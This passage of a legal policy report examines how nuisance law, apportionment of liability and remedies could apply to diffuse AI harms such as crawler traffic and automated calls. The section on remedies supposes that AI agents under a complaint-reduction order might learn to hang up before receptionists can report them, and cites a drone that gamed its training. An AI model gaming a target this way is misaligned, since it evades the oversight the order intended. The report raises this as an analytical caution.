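| But-for cause, capacity of 80, joint liability | A and B, each for the whole | $100 million | $100 million |
| Substantial factor, joint liability | A, B, C and D, each for the whole | $100 million | $100 million |
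| Substantial factor, division by share | A, B, C and D, each for its share | $95 million | $65 million |
| All contributors, joint liability | All five, each for the whole | $100 million | $100 million |
| All contributors, division by share | All five, each for its share | $100 million | $70 million |

Every rule is unfair to someone. If B is bankrupt and the hospitals collect everything from A, A can recover at most $30 million from C, D and E, so it pays $70 million for 40% of the traffic. If the court can reach only E, joint liability could make E pay $100 million for 5% of the traffic, while division by share would leave the hospitals with $5 million. Many American states have cut back joint liability because of cases like E's. Some keep it only for defendants who bear at least half of the fault, and none of these firms does.

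Dividing the loss by share of traffic looks the fairest, but it can leave the firms with too little reason to cut their traffic. Suppose the system slows down instead of crashing, and the loss grows with the square of the traffic. Without E's 5 units, the hospitals would have lost $90.25 million instead of $100 million. E's traffic therefore adds $9.75 million to the loss, but E pays only $5 million. A judge who charged every firm for the loss its traffic added would collect $171.5 million, far more than the hospitals lost. Courts generally aim to compensate victims for what they lost, so they would probably accept the weaker incentive.

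### The lake above Huaraz

Climate change is the hardest version of this problem that courts have faced, because billions of people contribute to it. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, co-owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below a lake that melting glaciers have been filling. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German energy company that had never operated in Peru, in its home city of Essen. He asked for RWE to pay for part of the flood protection his house needed.

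Lliuya asked RWE to pay a part of the cost equal to its share of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions since the Industrial Revolution. According to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*, he first put that share at 0.47% and later at 0.38%, which came to about €17,000. The share depends on which emissions one counts. Slaughter and May's *German court dismisses landmark climate case against energy company* also gives a figure of just under 0.24% for RWE's share of all carbon dioxide emissions.

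The Essen court dismissed the claim in 2016. According to Ashurst, the judges reasoned that the flood risk would remain even without RWE's emissions, so RWE was not a but-for cause. They also thought that nobody could trace a particular harm to a particular company once the emissions had mixed in the air. The five firms avoid liability by the same reasoning when the booking system can handle only 55 units.

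The Higher Regional Court of Hamm disagreed and let the case go ahead in 2017. Its judges travelled to Peru in 2022 to inspect the house. In May 2025 they accepted that a large emitter can in principle be liable under section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets owners act against people who interfere with their property. If such a company flatly refuses to help prevent a threatened harm, a court can hold it responsible for the costs "in proportion to their share of the emissions", as quoted by SpaceDaily.

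RWE had called its share of emissions a drop in the ocean. The judges replied that its share should be compared with those of other emitters, not with the total. By that measure RWE's share was substantial, and one study ranked the company 42nd among the world's large carbon producers. The judges also addressed the fear that anyone who drives a car could be sued. They said that a single person's emissions are normally too small to create liability, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Luciano Lliuya v. RWE AG*.

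The court rejected two of RWE's other defences. It held that a company of RWE's size could have known about the greenhouse effect since the mid-1960s, because it had a duty to follow the science relevant to its business. RWE had government permits for its power stations, but the court held that a permit does not oblige a stranger to tolerate a specific and imminent danger to his home.

Lliuya still lost. Court-appointed experts estimated a roughly 1% chance that a flood from the lake would threaten his house within 30 years, and said any water that reached it would be only centimetres deep. His side wanted to multiply the risk by two to four to account for future warming, but the judges said the risk would still be below 5%, which was too low.

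RWE (2025) stressed that the claim had failed, and warned that civil liability for climate change would have unforeseeable consequences for German industry. Supporters of the claim have stressed the principle, which the judges stated but did not have to apply to decide the case. RWE paid Lliuya nothing. His claim also shows a practical weakness of dividing liability by share. He spent almost ten years in court over €17,000, with the backing of a campaign group, and few people would sue for that long to win so little for themselves.

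Comparing the size of each contribution could help people harmed by AI if a few contributors are much larger than the rest. Suppose two million people use the same company's shopping agent, and every agent checks a small shop's website once an hour for discounts. Each user's contribution is tiny, but if a judge attributes all the visits to the company that designed the agents, that company may be the largest contributor. The Iowa ruling on Pearson's televisions supports attributing them to the company, because it allowed a jury to hold a manufacturer responsible for a computer that somebody else was using.

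### When lawmakers take over

The US Supreme Court avoided the causation problem in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011). Eight states, New York City and three land trusts had sued five power companies for public nuisance under federal common law. The companies emitted 650 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, about a tenth of the American total and 2.5% of the world's. All eight justices who took part agreed that the Clean Air Act had displaced the claim, because Congress had given the Environmental Protection Agency the power to regulate these emissions. The claim was displaced whether or not the agency had used that power yet. Justice Ginsburg wrote that an agency is better equipped than a judge to weigh the science and the costs.

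The ruling still stands, but its basis looks less secure. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case* reports that in February 2026 the EPA rescinded its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. This makes it awkward for a company to argue that Congress gave the job of regulating these gases to the EPA, because the EPA now denies having that job.

The 2011 decision also left open whether people could sue under the law of a single state. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, have been trying to do that since 2018, when they sued ExxonMobil and Suncor for public and private nuisance, trespass, conspiracy and unjust enrichment, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cert Grant in Climate Case* (2026). More than two dozen similar cases are pending in the United States, as Inside Climate News reported in *Boulder, Colorado, and Big Oil Prepare for High-Stakes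 Clash in Supreme Court*, and none has reached trial.

The Supreme Court heard *Suncor v. Boulder County* on October 5, 2026. The companies argued that the structure of the Constitution prevents a state from applying its own law to emissions elsewhere. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) describes several justices as sceptical. Chief Justice Roberts observed that people can often sue in their own state over conduct that has effects in every state. But Justice Kavanaugh suggested that Boulder faced a "wall of precedents" on pollution that crosses state lines. One is *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987), which made Vermont landowners rely on New York's nuisance law because the paper mill polluting their lake was in New York.

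Boulder's lawyer said the case was about deception, not emissions. That resembles the theory that succeeded against the lead paint companies, and it has the advantage of focusing on two large sellers rather than the millions of people who burned the fuel. However, Boulder would also have to prove that the deception led people to burn more fuel than they otherwise would have. Justice Kagan suggested that Boulder's theory of injury still seemed to rest on excessive emissions.

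The justices may not settle any of this. They also asked whether they could hear the case before Colorado's courts had finished with it, and Justices Thomas and Jackson pressed the point. Only eight of the nine justices took part, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* (2026). A tie would leave in place the Colorado ruling that let Boulder proceed. The Court usually decides all of a term's cases by early July.

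New Zealand's parliament has stopped a claim of this kind that the country's Supreme Court had allowed to go to trial. Mike Smith, a Māori leader and climate activist, sued several large companies in 2019, including the dairy exporter Fonterra, for public nuisance, negligence and a proposed new wrong of damaging the climate system. Two lower courts dismissed his claims, but in February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously sent all of them to trial, without deciding whether he should win.

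On August 18, 2026, New Zealand's parliament voted by 67 to 53 to bar tort liability for harm caused by greenhouse gas emissions, even in cases already under way (News Wire, *Parliament votes 67 to 53 to end climate lawsuits*, 2026). The law took effect six days later, though a later parliament could repeal it. *New Zealand’s Shameful Climate Tort Law* (Bookman, 2026) calls it the first national law to rule out such liability comprehensively. In 2024, staff from Fonterra and Z Energy, two of the companies Smith was suing, had given the prime minister's office a note that proposed a similar amendment.

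In the New Zealand Government's *Government clarifies climate change tort law* (2026), the justice minister, Paul Goldsmith, argued that piecemeal lawsuits are a poor way to handle climate change and that the country already had an emissions trading scheme, which makes many businesses pay for what they emit. He also complained that the case was creating uncertainty for investors. The argument about trading has some force, because a price on every tonne reaches contributors too small for a court to bother with, and nobody has to trace their carbon to a particular flood. But it doesn't compensate people who have already been harmed, which was part of what Smith wanted a court to consider.

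An AI company could not yet make Goldsmith's argument about most of the loads its products place on other people's systems, because no comparable scheme charges for them. If Congress gave an agency the power to limit these loads, the company would immediately cite *American Electric Power*. That decision concerned federal common law, so state claims might survive, but the company would then ask which state's law applied. A data centre in Virginia may run an agent that a company in California designed for a customer in Ohio, and it is unclear which of the three corresponds to the paper mill.

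### Crawlers, bug reports and preprints

Websites already face a version of the wheelbarrow problem, in which many small contributions add up to a harm. AI companies use crawlers, programs that copy pages automatically, to collect material for training models or answering questions. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs, or bots. Bots generated about 35% of its page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic.

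The difference arises because human readers tend to want the same pages. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages on servers near its readers and can supply them cheaply. Crawlers request everything, including obscure pages held only in its central data centres. When former president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, so many people watched a video of one of his debates that some of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour. Wikimedia could normally have handled the audience, but crawlers had already taken much of its spare capacity. The harm was therefore partly all-or-nothing, the kind for which the but-for test works worst.

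A heavy load sometimes comes from a single source. Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, found that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes from it in May 2024, at a cost of more than $5,000. It blocked the crawler and asked the company responsible about reimbursement. In 2025, Drew DeVault, who runs the code-hosting site SourceHut, could not tell whether his site's load came from many small contributors or one large one. He described crawlers that used tens of thousands of addresses, many of them home internet connections, each making no more than one request in any period he measured.

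People who maintain free software face a similar burden on their time. The curl project makes a data-transfer tool built into billions of devices, and it used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's reports were worthless AI-written text, and that only about 5% of all reports identified a real flaw. Each report occupied three or four people, sometimes for hours. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. Better models can write better reports, but volunteers still have to check even the correct ones and fix the flaws.

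The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before journals review them, had the same difficulty. Its monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026. On October 1 it limited each submitter to two papers a month. It called the limit a stopgap in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Moderators had been seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose in October, to a record 42,152.

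October has an extra day, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, and submissions might have grown faster without the cap. Still, the figures show that a limit on each person can do little when the load comes from very many people. If everyone kept to two papers, more than 21,000 people must have submitted papers in October. Ten researchers who post one paper each in a month add as much load as one who posts ten, and the cap doesn't affect them.

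### Rationing instead of suing

These hosts mostly protected themselves without going to court. Many small sites installed Anubis, a free program that makes a visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before it can load a page. The puzzle takes little computing for one reader but adds up to a large bill for a crawler that wants a million pages. In effect, each crawler's operator bears a cost in proportion to its share of the requests, as a court might order, but nobody has to identify the crawler. The operator spends that money on electricity and computing time, so the host receives none of it.

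Suing the owner of a single crawler would seldom be worthwhile. If 200 crawlers together cost a site $50,000 a year, the average crawler is responsible for $250, and the legal fees for finding out who owns it would be higher than that. This expense is probably a bigger obstacle than the law. Heavy crawling can stop a computer system from working properly, which the emails in *Intel v. Hamidi* did not do, so the largest crawlers might be liable even under existing law on trespass to chattels.

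Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, partly for trespass to chattels, alleging that Anthropic's bots had visited its site more than 100,000 times after the company said it had blocked them. Unlike a volunteer project, Reddit could name one wealthy defendant and had a business to protect as well as its servers, because it sells access to its users' posts.

The absence of lawsuits doesn't show that hosts find the loads tolerable. McKenna and Hartzog note that people sometimes adapt once an unusual activity becomes normal, which can reduce the need for legal intervention, and Anubis is one such adaptation. But like the net curtains in the Tate case, the hosts' defences leave it to the victims to avoid the harm, and they also burden users who did nothing wrong. Readers with old phones wait longer for pages, careful researchers with three finished papers have to hold one back, and people who find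 real flaws in curl no longer get paid.

Nuisance law would therefore be most useful here against a few large contributors that a host can identify, such as the owner of the crawler that downloaded 73 terabytes. A rule that is easy to apply to every request will usually do more good than suing the thousands of others.

### Working out who did what

Lliuya could calculate RWE's share because researchers can estimate a company's emissions from records of the fuel it has produced or burned. Every tonne of carbon dioxide also causes the same warming, so it didn't matter whose emissions reached the Andes. A court dividing responsibility for an AI harm would need similar records and some assurance that each unit of use does about the same amount of harm.

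AI companies keep logs of who sent what and when, at least for a time, and courts can obtain them. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld an order that OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case. In a dispute over who caused a traffic jam, a judge might reasonably ask for counts of requests instead, to avoid disclosing so many private conversations. Nobody keeps a central log for an open-weight model that people run on their own computers.

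Websites keep logs too, but a crawler can give a false name or use a stranger's IP address, as DeVault found. Some companies' bots now sign each request cryptographically, which proves who sent it. Signing is voluntary, so companies that behave badly can stay anonymous. Websites can refuse or slow down unsigned requests, which gives honest operators a reason to sign.

A court would need text and pictures to carry a mark showing which model produced them. Google's SynthID puts a hidden pattern into generated images, and into text by slightly changing the choice of words. Content Credentials, a standard that several technology companies support, attaches a signed record of a picture's origin to the file. Both work less well when someone tries to defeat them, since rewriting a paragraph weakens the pattern and taking a screenshot usually removes the record. A clerk at a small claims court swamped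 with AI-written filings can count them but can't reliably tell which company's chatbot wrote each one.

Even good records might not identify the right defendant. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) gives the example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free model from the United States. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company is a fairly clear defendant, but what the American developer owes is unsettled. Tran considers whether pooled funds could pay victims without resolving such questions, as they do for some vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents.

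A fund would still need a way to set each company's contribution. The obvious measure is usage, which no public body audits for AI companies, although network companies publish estimates of how much crawling each one does. Usage is also a worse guide to AI harm than tonnes of carbon are to climate harm. If companies paid by the number of words their models produced, a popular homework tutor would pay far more than a small service that wrote only fraudulent legal claims.

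## Injunctions, damages and bargaining

Once a court has found a nuisance and decided who is responsible, it has to choose a remedy. It can issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it, or award damages, which are money for the victim's loss. A neighbour who wins an injunction can name a price for giving it up, whereas the judge sets damages according to what they think the harm is worth.

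### Meat or crops

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. Stopping the confectioner's mortars in *Sturges v Bridgman* protected the doctor but harmed the confectioner, and the trouble arose from the consulting room as well as the mortars. Most economists at the time thought a factory owner should pay for the harm his smoke did, through damages or an equivalent tax, or else keep his factory away from houses, which Coase thought addressed only half of the problem.

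Coase's main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's unfenced land. A third steer destroys another $3 worth of crops a year. Suppose it would earn the rancher $2. If he has to pay for the crops, he won't keep it. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer can offer him $2.50 to get rid of it, and both come out ahead. If the steer would earn him $4, he keeps it under either rule, because he would still profit after paying the $3 and the farmer won't offer more than $3 to remove it. With four steers the yearly damage reaches $10, and whoever bears the loss will put up a fence that costs $9 a year. So if bargaining costs nothing, the number of cattle is the same under either rule, and the law affects only who pays.

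Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, added a qualification. A legal right makes its holder richer, which can change the bargain. A poor man who would never sell his peace and quiet for $1,000 may not have $1,000 to buy it with. There is a moral objection too, since many people don't accept that someone who coughs is as much a cause of the problem as the owner of the chimney. Brian Simpson attacked Coase's account of *Sturges* in 1996 to expose what he saw as ethical faults in the whole approach, as Campbell and Klaes (2016) recount in *What Did Ronald Coase Know about the Law of Tort?*

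Coase called the assumption that bargaining costs nothing "very unrealistic". People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. When that costs more than they would gain from the deal, the judge's ruling stands, even if it favours the less valuable activity.

### Four possible rulings

Calabresi and Melamed split the judge's decision into who has the right and how strongly the law protects it. Under what they call a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it at a price its holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may override the right by paying a price set by a court. Either party can hold the right under either rule, so there are four possible rulings.

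| | Other side must buy the holder's consent | Other side may pay a price set by the court |
|---|---|---|
| Victim has the right | Injunction | Damages only |
| Polluter has the right | No liability | Victim can stop the activity but must compensate the polluter |

The doctor in *Sturges* got an injunction, so the confectioner could keep pounding only if he paid the doctor enough to agree. In *Bryant v Lefever* (1879), the plaintiff's neighbours had rebuilt their house in 1876 with a higher wall and stacked timber on the roof, after which his chimneys smoked whenever he lit a fire. A jury awarded him £40, but the appeal judges reversed the award because the neighbours were entitled to build. Bramwell, who had written the rule of give and take, thought the plaintiff had caused the nuisance himself by lighting his fires. Coase answered that the wall and the fires had caused it together. The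 plaintiff could still have paid his neighbours to move the timber.

Calabresi and Melamed think property rules, meaning an injunction or a finding of no liability, are adequate where bargaining is easy, since the parties can correct a judge's mistake. They see a case for damages where bargaining is hard and the judge can't tell who could prevent the harm more cheaply. A polluter who pays for all the harm and carries on has shown that the activity is worth more than the harm, and one who can't afford to pay will stop. Many later writers doubt that property rules are better even where bargaining is easy, according to *Optional Law in Property*, though several property scholars still defend them as the normal rule.

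### A cement plant and a feedlot

Oscar Boomer and his neighbours near Albany, New York, lived with dirt, smoke and vibration from a cement plant that had cost its owner more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. The trial judge put the total permanent damage to seven claimants at $185,000. Under New York's rule, courts stopped any nuisance that did substantial damage, whatever that cost the defendant. In an earlier case, a pulp mill had cost over $1 million and the farmer downstream was losing only about $100 a year, but the court still ordered the mill to stop polluting the stream.

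In *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970), New York's Court of Appeals abandoned that rule. It ordered an injunction that would end once the company paid the neighbours for their permanent losses. Judge Bergan considered giving the company 18 months to find a cleaner method, but he doubted that one firm could quickly invent a method the whole industry lacked. He also saw that the threat of closure would pressure the company to settle. With an ordinary injunction, any one of the seven neighbours could have held out for a million dollars, and a company with $45 million at stake might have paid it.

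Judge Jasen objected that the court was "licensing a continuing wrong", and that a company that had already paid would have no reason to reduce its dust. He was right about this plant, because the payment covered all its future dust. Bergan replied that the risk of having to pay would encourage research, but that risk mainly motivates plants that haven't paid yet. Paying for each year's harm as it occurs would preserve the incentive but require repeated lawsuits. Yearly payment would suit AI better, since developers change their products so often that a court could hardly estimate the permanent harm a chatbot does.

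Calabresi and Melamed wrote that legal scholars did not read any nuisance cases in which the victim paid to stop the activity. Their article appeared in April 1972, a few weeks after Arizona's highest court had decided such a case. The developer Del Webb had bought 20,000 acres of farmland outside Phoenix in 1959, at $750 an acre, to build a retirement town called Sun City. Collins writes in *Indemnification Of A Nuisance Defendant For Costs Incurred* that land around the edge of Phoenix cost about $2,000 an acre, so 20,000 acres there would have cost $25 million more. The houses spread south towards a cattle feedlot that was also growing. It eventually held 20,000 to 30,000 animals, and 30,000 cattle produce over a million pounds of wet manure a day. Webb complained that the smell and flies had made more than 1,300 plots unfit to sell for housing.

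In *Spur Industries, Inc. v. Del E. Webb Development Co.* (1972), the Arizona Supreme Court ordered the feedlot to stop, for the sake of the residents. But it made Webb pay a reasonable amount of the cost of moving or closing the feedlot, because Webb had brought the residents there. Collins points out that the court did not make clear whether Webb owed all of the feedlot's losses or only some. Calabresi and Melamed had thought courts would rarely use this remedy because they would struggle to divide the cost among many victims, but in this case a single developer could pay it.

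Making the complaining party pay to end a nuisance could occasionally suit an AI dispute. Suppose a research crawler has visited a little-used server for years without causing trouble. A company then moves ten thousand small shops onto the server, and the crawler slows them down. It would be fair to make the company pay for rewriting the crawler. Calabresi and Melamed also give a distributional reason for this remedy. If a factory employs poor workers and its cheap coal pollutes a rich district, making the homeowners pay for cleaner coal removes the smoke without endangering the jobs.

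### Noise at a racing stadium

English judges have traditionally preferred injunctions. Estates Gazette reports that they would award money instead only if all four conditions were met: the injury was small, a court could value it, a small payment was enough, and an injunction would be oppressive.

The UK Supreme Court relaxed this approach in *Coventry v Lawrence* (2014). Katherine Lawrence and Raymond Shields had moved into a house near the racing stadium in 2006, and the trial judge had ordered the operators to limit their noise. The Supreme Court restored that order, though it had no immediate effect because a fire had badly damaged the house and nobody had rebuilt it. An injunction is still the starting point, and a defendant who would rather pay damages must show why they should be enough. But the court thought judges had recently been too ready to grant injunctions without considering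 damages. One view, published by the Property Litigation Association (2015), is that the ruling restored flexibility but increased uncertainty.

The stadium had held planning permission since 1975. The court ruled that a planning authority cannot take away a neighbour's right to object to a nuisance without compensating her. Planning permission may still be useful evidence. If it allows noise from 8.30 in the morning, a neighbour who says the noise should not start before 9.30 has more to prove. Permission for the activity causing the nuisance can also count in favour of damages over an injunction. An English court might treat a regulator's approval of an AI model in the same way. The approval would not defeat a nuisance claim, but it might persuade the judge to award damages and let the service continue.

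### Ten thousand people who lose $50

Bargaining and lawsuits both get much harder when there are many victims and each loses little. Suppose an AI company's agents call 10,000 self-employed tradespeople for quotes that few customers will accept, costing each one $50 of working time a year. Preventing this would cost the company $300,000 a year and save the tradespeople $500,000, for a net gain of $200,000. Joining a collective deal would cost each victim another $40, mostly in time spent reading and checking it.

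If the company isn't liable, the victims have to pay it to stop. Each would owe $30 towards the $300,000 and spend $40 on joining, a total of $70 to avoid a $50 loss. The deal is worthwhile only if each share is less than $10, which would take more than 30,000 people. Even if joining were free, each victim could refuse to pay and hope that the others would cover the full amount, which Calabresi and Melamed call the freeloader problem.

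An injunction works better here, but only because prevention is fairly cheap. To keep calling, the company would have to pay each victim at least $90, or $900,000 in total, so it spends $300,000 on prevention instead. If prevention cost $600,000, everyone combined would be better off if the calls continued. The company would still stop them, because prevention would cost less than paying the victims, and the injunction would waste $100,000. A single stubborn electrician could also demand far more than $90.

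A victim is unlikely to sue alone. She could win only about $50, a harm that small might not count as a substantial interference, and American claimants normally pay their own lawyers even when they win. If she did get an injunction and enforce it, the other 9,999 victims would benefit without paying any of the cost.

An attorney general could sue on everyone's behalf, so nobody would have to spend $40 to join. But the claim needs a willing official and a public right. That right may be missing when 10,000 people each lose their own working time, because they are much like a hundred owners along a polluted stream, whose separate losses don't by themselves make the pollution a public nuisance.

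In a class action, one victim sues for all of them. In American federal courts, a class that seeks damages normally covers everyone who fits its description and doesn't opt out, so joining takes almost no money or effort. A company that expects to pay $500,000 for every year of calls would rather spend $300,000 to end them. If the lawyers took $150,000 of the first year's award, each victim would get $35. The claims must have enough in common, which is easier to show if one company's logs record all the calls. Many technology companies' terms of service forbid class actions by their users, but these victims never agreed to any terms. Such claims are much harder to bring in England. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court rejected a claim against Google on behalf of more than four million iPhone users because the claimant had not tried to prove what each of them had suffered.

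A charge per unit of harm doesn't require a lawsuit. If the agents make a million calls a year, a charge of 50 cents a call equals the harm, and the company again prefers to spend $300,000 rather than pay $500,000. The company also has a reason to make partial improvements. If a $50,000 change would eliminate 400,000 calls, it saves the company $200,000 in charges, and no judge has to know about the change.

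The table adds up the cost to everyone over one year. The costs of arranging the last three solutions are assumptions.

| | Remaining harm | Prevention | Cost of arranging it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | $500,000 | $0 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Victims pay the company to stop | $0 | $300,000 | $400,000 | $700,000 |
| Public action | $0 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Class action | $0 | $300,000 | $150,000 | $450,000 |
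| Charge per call | $0 | $300,000 | $50,000 | $350,000 |

Coase would have asked how the victims could protect themselves. If a $10 filter blocked the calls, all 10,000 victims could be protected for $100,000, and a charge that made the company spend $300,000 instead would waste $200,000. He had a point, but a judge who followed *Fearn* might not expect the victims to buy filters. If filters are the cheapest solution, the company could buy them for everyone.

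### Orders that suit software

The order in *Coventry* limited the noise without closing the stadium, and a limit on rate or volume can likewise restrain software without shutting it down. A judge might limit an AI company to two automated calls a day to any one clinic. Both sides could check compliance from call records, and the judge would not need to understand the model.

A judge could instead order a change to a default setting. If the agent checked a clinic's website first and rang only when the patient asked it to, most of the calls would probably stop, because people tend to leave defaults alone. A patient who needed the agent to call could still ask it to. The order would also have to bar the company from pestering people to switch the calls back on.

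Ordering a change in what a model has learned is harder. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) describes engineers training a drone to fly towards the centre of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, they switched it off and carried it back inside, so it learned to fly out when it was far from the centre. A court order can go wrong in the same way. If a judge told the company to halve complaints, its agents might learn to hang up before the receptionist could find out whom to complain about. A fixed limit in ordinary code around the model is safer than a target the model can learn to get round.

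Orders that protect a particular group, such as New Mexico's rules for children, also require the company to know who belongs to that group. A law professor quoted in PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* thinks companies can check ages without invading privacy, but not easily.

Money for repair is a suitable remedy when harm lasts after the conduct has ended, as when clerks have to remove forged deeds from a land registry one by one. But the money helps only if it is spent well. New Mexico's attorney general told the Cibola Citizen that the state's executive and legislature would be involved in deciding how to use Meta's $567 million.

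Withdrawing a product is the most drastic remedy. Lemley and Casey discuss taking a harmful system offline permanently, which they call a "robot death penalty". For a general-purpose model this would usually be excessive, because it would end useful services such as homework tutoring along with the nuisance calls. Withdrawal makes more sense for a product whose only purpose is harmful, such as an app that turns ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes.

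### Undoing a release

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it in an afternoon. That stops new harm, but it doesn't remove the pictures and filings the model has already produced, and it may hurt businesses that built their products on the model. A judge could reduce their losses by delaying the injunction for a few months so they can switch to another model, which is roughly what Jasen wanted to do for the cement plant.

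Once an open-weight model has been released, an injunction comes too late to affect the copies on private computers. The developer can take down its own copy and stop publishing updates, and the court can order the main download sites to remove theirs. These steps may still be worth taking because casual users mostly take what is easy to find and move on when a better model appears, although professional fraudsters will keep their copies for as long as they work.

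An open release changes how the four rulings apply. Afterward, an injunction cannot restore the victims' position, and they may have no right left to sell, since the developer can no longer stop the harm at any price. The court can still award damages, but if the developer could not pay them, it has to act before the release, when the harm is only a prediction. Judges in nuisance cases sometimes forbid conduct that has not happened yet, but they want strong evidence that the harm is coming, which a developer's own test results might provide.

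### One court and a worldwide service

The cement plant stood in one place, so one court could deal with all of it. A chatbot may serve people in a hundred countries from the same set of weights. If a judge in one country orders a change, the company can make it everywhere or run a separate version for that jurisdiction. Meta told the New Mexico court that the state's requests would force it to build apps for New Mexico alone, according to The Verge Today's *Meta threatens leaving new mexico* (2026).

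Courts have disagreed about how far their orders should reach. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court ordered Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. Within months a federal judge in California ruled the order unenforceable in the United States because it conflicted with Section 230. Two years later the European Union's highest court held that people with a right under EU law to have links about themselves removed cannot insist that Google remove them worldwide.

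A local order is less likely to cause such conflicts, and some remedies are easy to apply locally, since a company can set call limits, night-time hours and defaults by region. But keeping a separately trained model for each state would be expensive, so a company ordered to retrain might prefer to change the model for everyone or leave the state. Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* reports that the New Mexico judge left infinite scroll and autoplay to legislators and the executive, partly to avoid putting Meta at a disadvantage against its competitors. Bergan had similarly left New York's wider air pollution to government, which could regulate every plant at once.

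An order that protects bystanders should depend on where the bystanders are, whereas New Mexico's order against Meta depends on the location of the users. To protect clinics from automated calls, a New Mexico judge could restrict the calls made to clinics in the state. The order would cover an agent calling a New Mexico clinic for a patient in Ohio, but not one calling a Texas clinic for a patient in New Mexico.

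## Turning the tests into rules for AI

The owners of smelters, museums and pharmacies mostly learned that they had committed a nuisance from court rulings years after the event, but an AI company would rather know before it releases a product. Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, suggested a general rule in an October 2016 lecture, published the next year as *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data*.

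### Algorithmic nuisance

Balkin's laws of robotics bind the people and companies that use robots, unlike Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which bind the robots themselves. Under Balkin's laws, companies owe good faith to their own users, much as doctors and lawyers owe it to their clients. They also owe everyone else a duty not to be "algorithmic nuisances", by which he meant exploiting their better data and greater computing power to make the public bear the costs of their business. He compared the harm to "socially unjustified 'pollution'", which he thought was a better analogy than intentional discrimination. A program has no good or bad intentions, so a court that looks for a motive may overlook the harm.

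In a later article, *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society* (2018), Balkin applied the idea to people who seek a job or a loan from a business that relies on a scoring program. These people have no contract with whoever scores them. Ordinary negligence law can deal with a badly built program, but Balkin was more interested in programs that a business can reasonably use. An employer with fifty vacancies may not mind if its software rejects hundreds of suitable people, as long as the fifty it accepts are good. The harm builds up as other companies buy the same scores and use them in their own decisions, as if each were adding a little pollution to a river that everybody uses.

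Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects 30% of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, only about six suitable applicants in a million will be rejected by all ten, but if they all rely on the same score, that number rises to 300,000, even though no employer has become less careful.

Nuisance law suits this problem because it can make people liable for doing too much of something, even if they do it carefully. Balkin (2015) argued in *The Path of Robotics Law* that harm need not be physical to be serious, since an algorithm that destabilises a securities market can be catastrophic without injuring anyone. He suggested that lawyers focus on robots' ability to break limbs partly because judges had limited liability for purely economic losses from digital technology.

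Balkin did not explain how to tell a justified cost from an unjustified one. Every hiring decision disappoints somebody, and a rejected applicant may have had no more right to the job than the old baker had to his customers. He also did not say how much cumulative harm is too much, or how to divide that harm among the firms that contributed. He devoted one sentence to the remedy, writing that companies should bear the costs they shift onto others.

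In the abstract of his 2017 reply, reprinted in the blog post *Turing and a Fourth Law of Robotics* (2017), the law professor Frank Pasquale proposed using a wider range of methods to identify algorithmic nuisances and adding a fourth law to make the other three workable. The fourth law would require a robot always to reveal who created, controls or owns it. This would help courts divide responsibility, because they cannot apportion the harm from fifty delivery robots without knowing whose they are. Tal Zarsky, reviewing the later article for Jotwell, drew attention to people who rearrange their lives to suit an algorithm, a harm that would not appear in any record of rejected applications.

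Lu (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, also starts from harms too small to notice one at a time. A hundred attempts to manipulate someone may change her decision even if no single attempt would. Lu proposes that developers assess these combined harms and disclose more about their systems, and that individuals gain rights over how AI is used on them. This would reveal more harms, but a regulator would still have to decide how much harm the public must tolerate.

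### Seven questions

The tests from the nuisance cases can supply some of what Balkin left out. The procedure below is this report's own combination of those tests, and no court has adopted it.

| Question | What the answer decides |
|---|---|
| Is there a protected private interest or a shared public one? | Without either, the claim fails |
| Is the harm more than lost custom or a changed price? | If not, the problem belongs to competition law, copyright or social policy |
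| Would an ordinary person find it substantial? | A trivial private harm fails, but small harms to a shared resource count together |
| Is the conduct ordinary and considerate? | If it is both, the company has an excuse |
| Could the company avoid the harm for less than the harm costs? | If so, failing to do it is inconsiderate, and the excuse is lost |
| Can a court assign each contributor a share? | If not, a charge or a rule for everyone will work better than a lawsuit |
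| Which remedy fits? | Prefer the narrowest order that ends the harm, and add money for harm already done |

The hardest choice was what should replace land as the protected interest. Under these rules, a private interest counts only if the law already protects it in some other setting, as it protects a person's health or reputation, or the working of a telephone system. This keeps judges from inventing a right simply by calling its loss a nuisance, but people with a new kind of interest must wait for a legislature to protect it.

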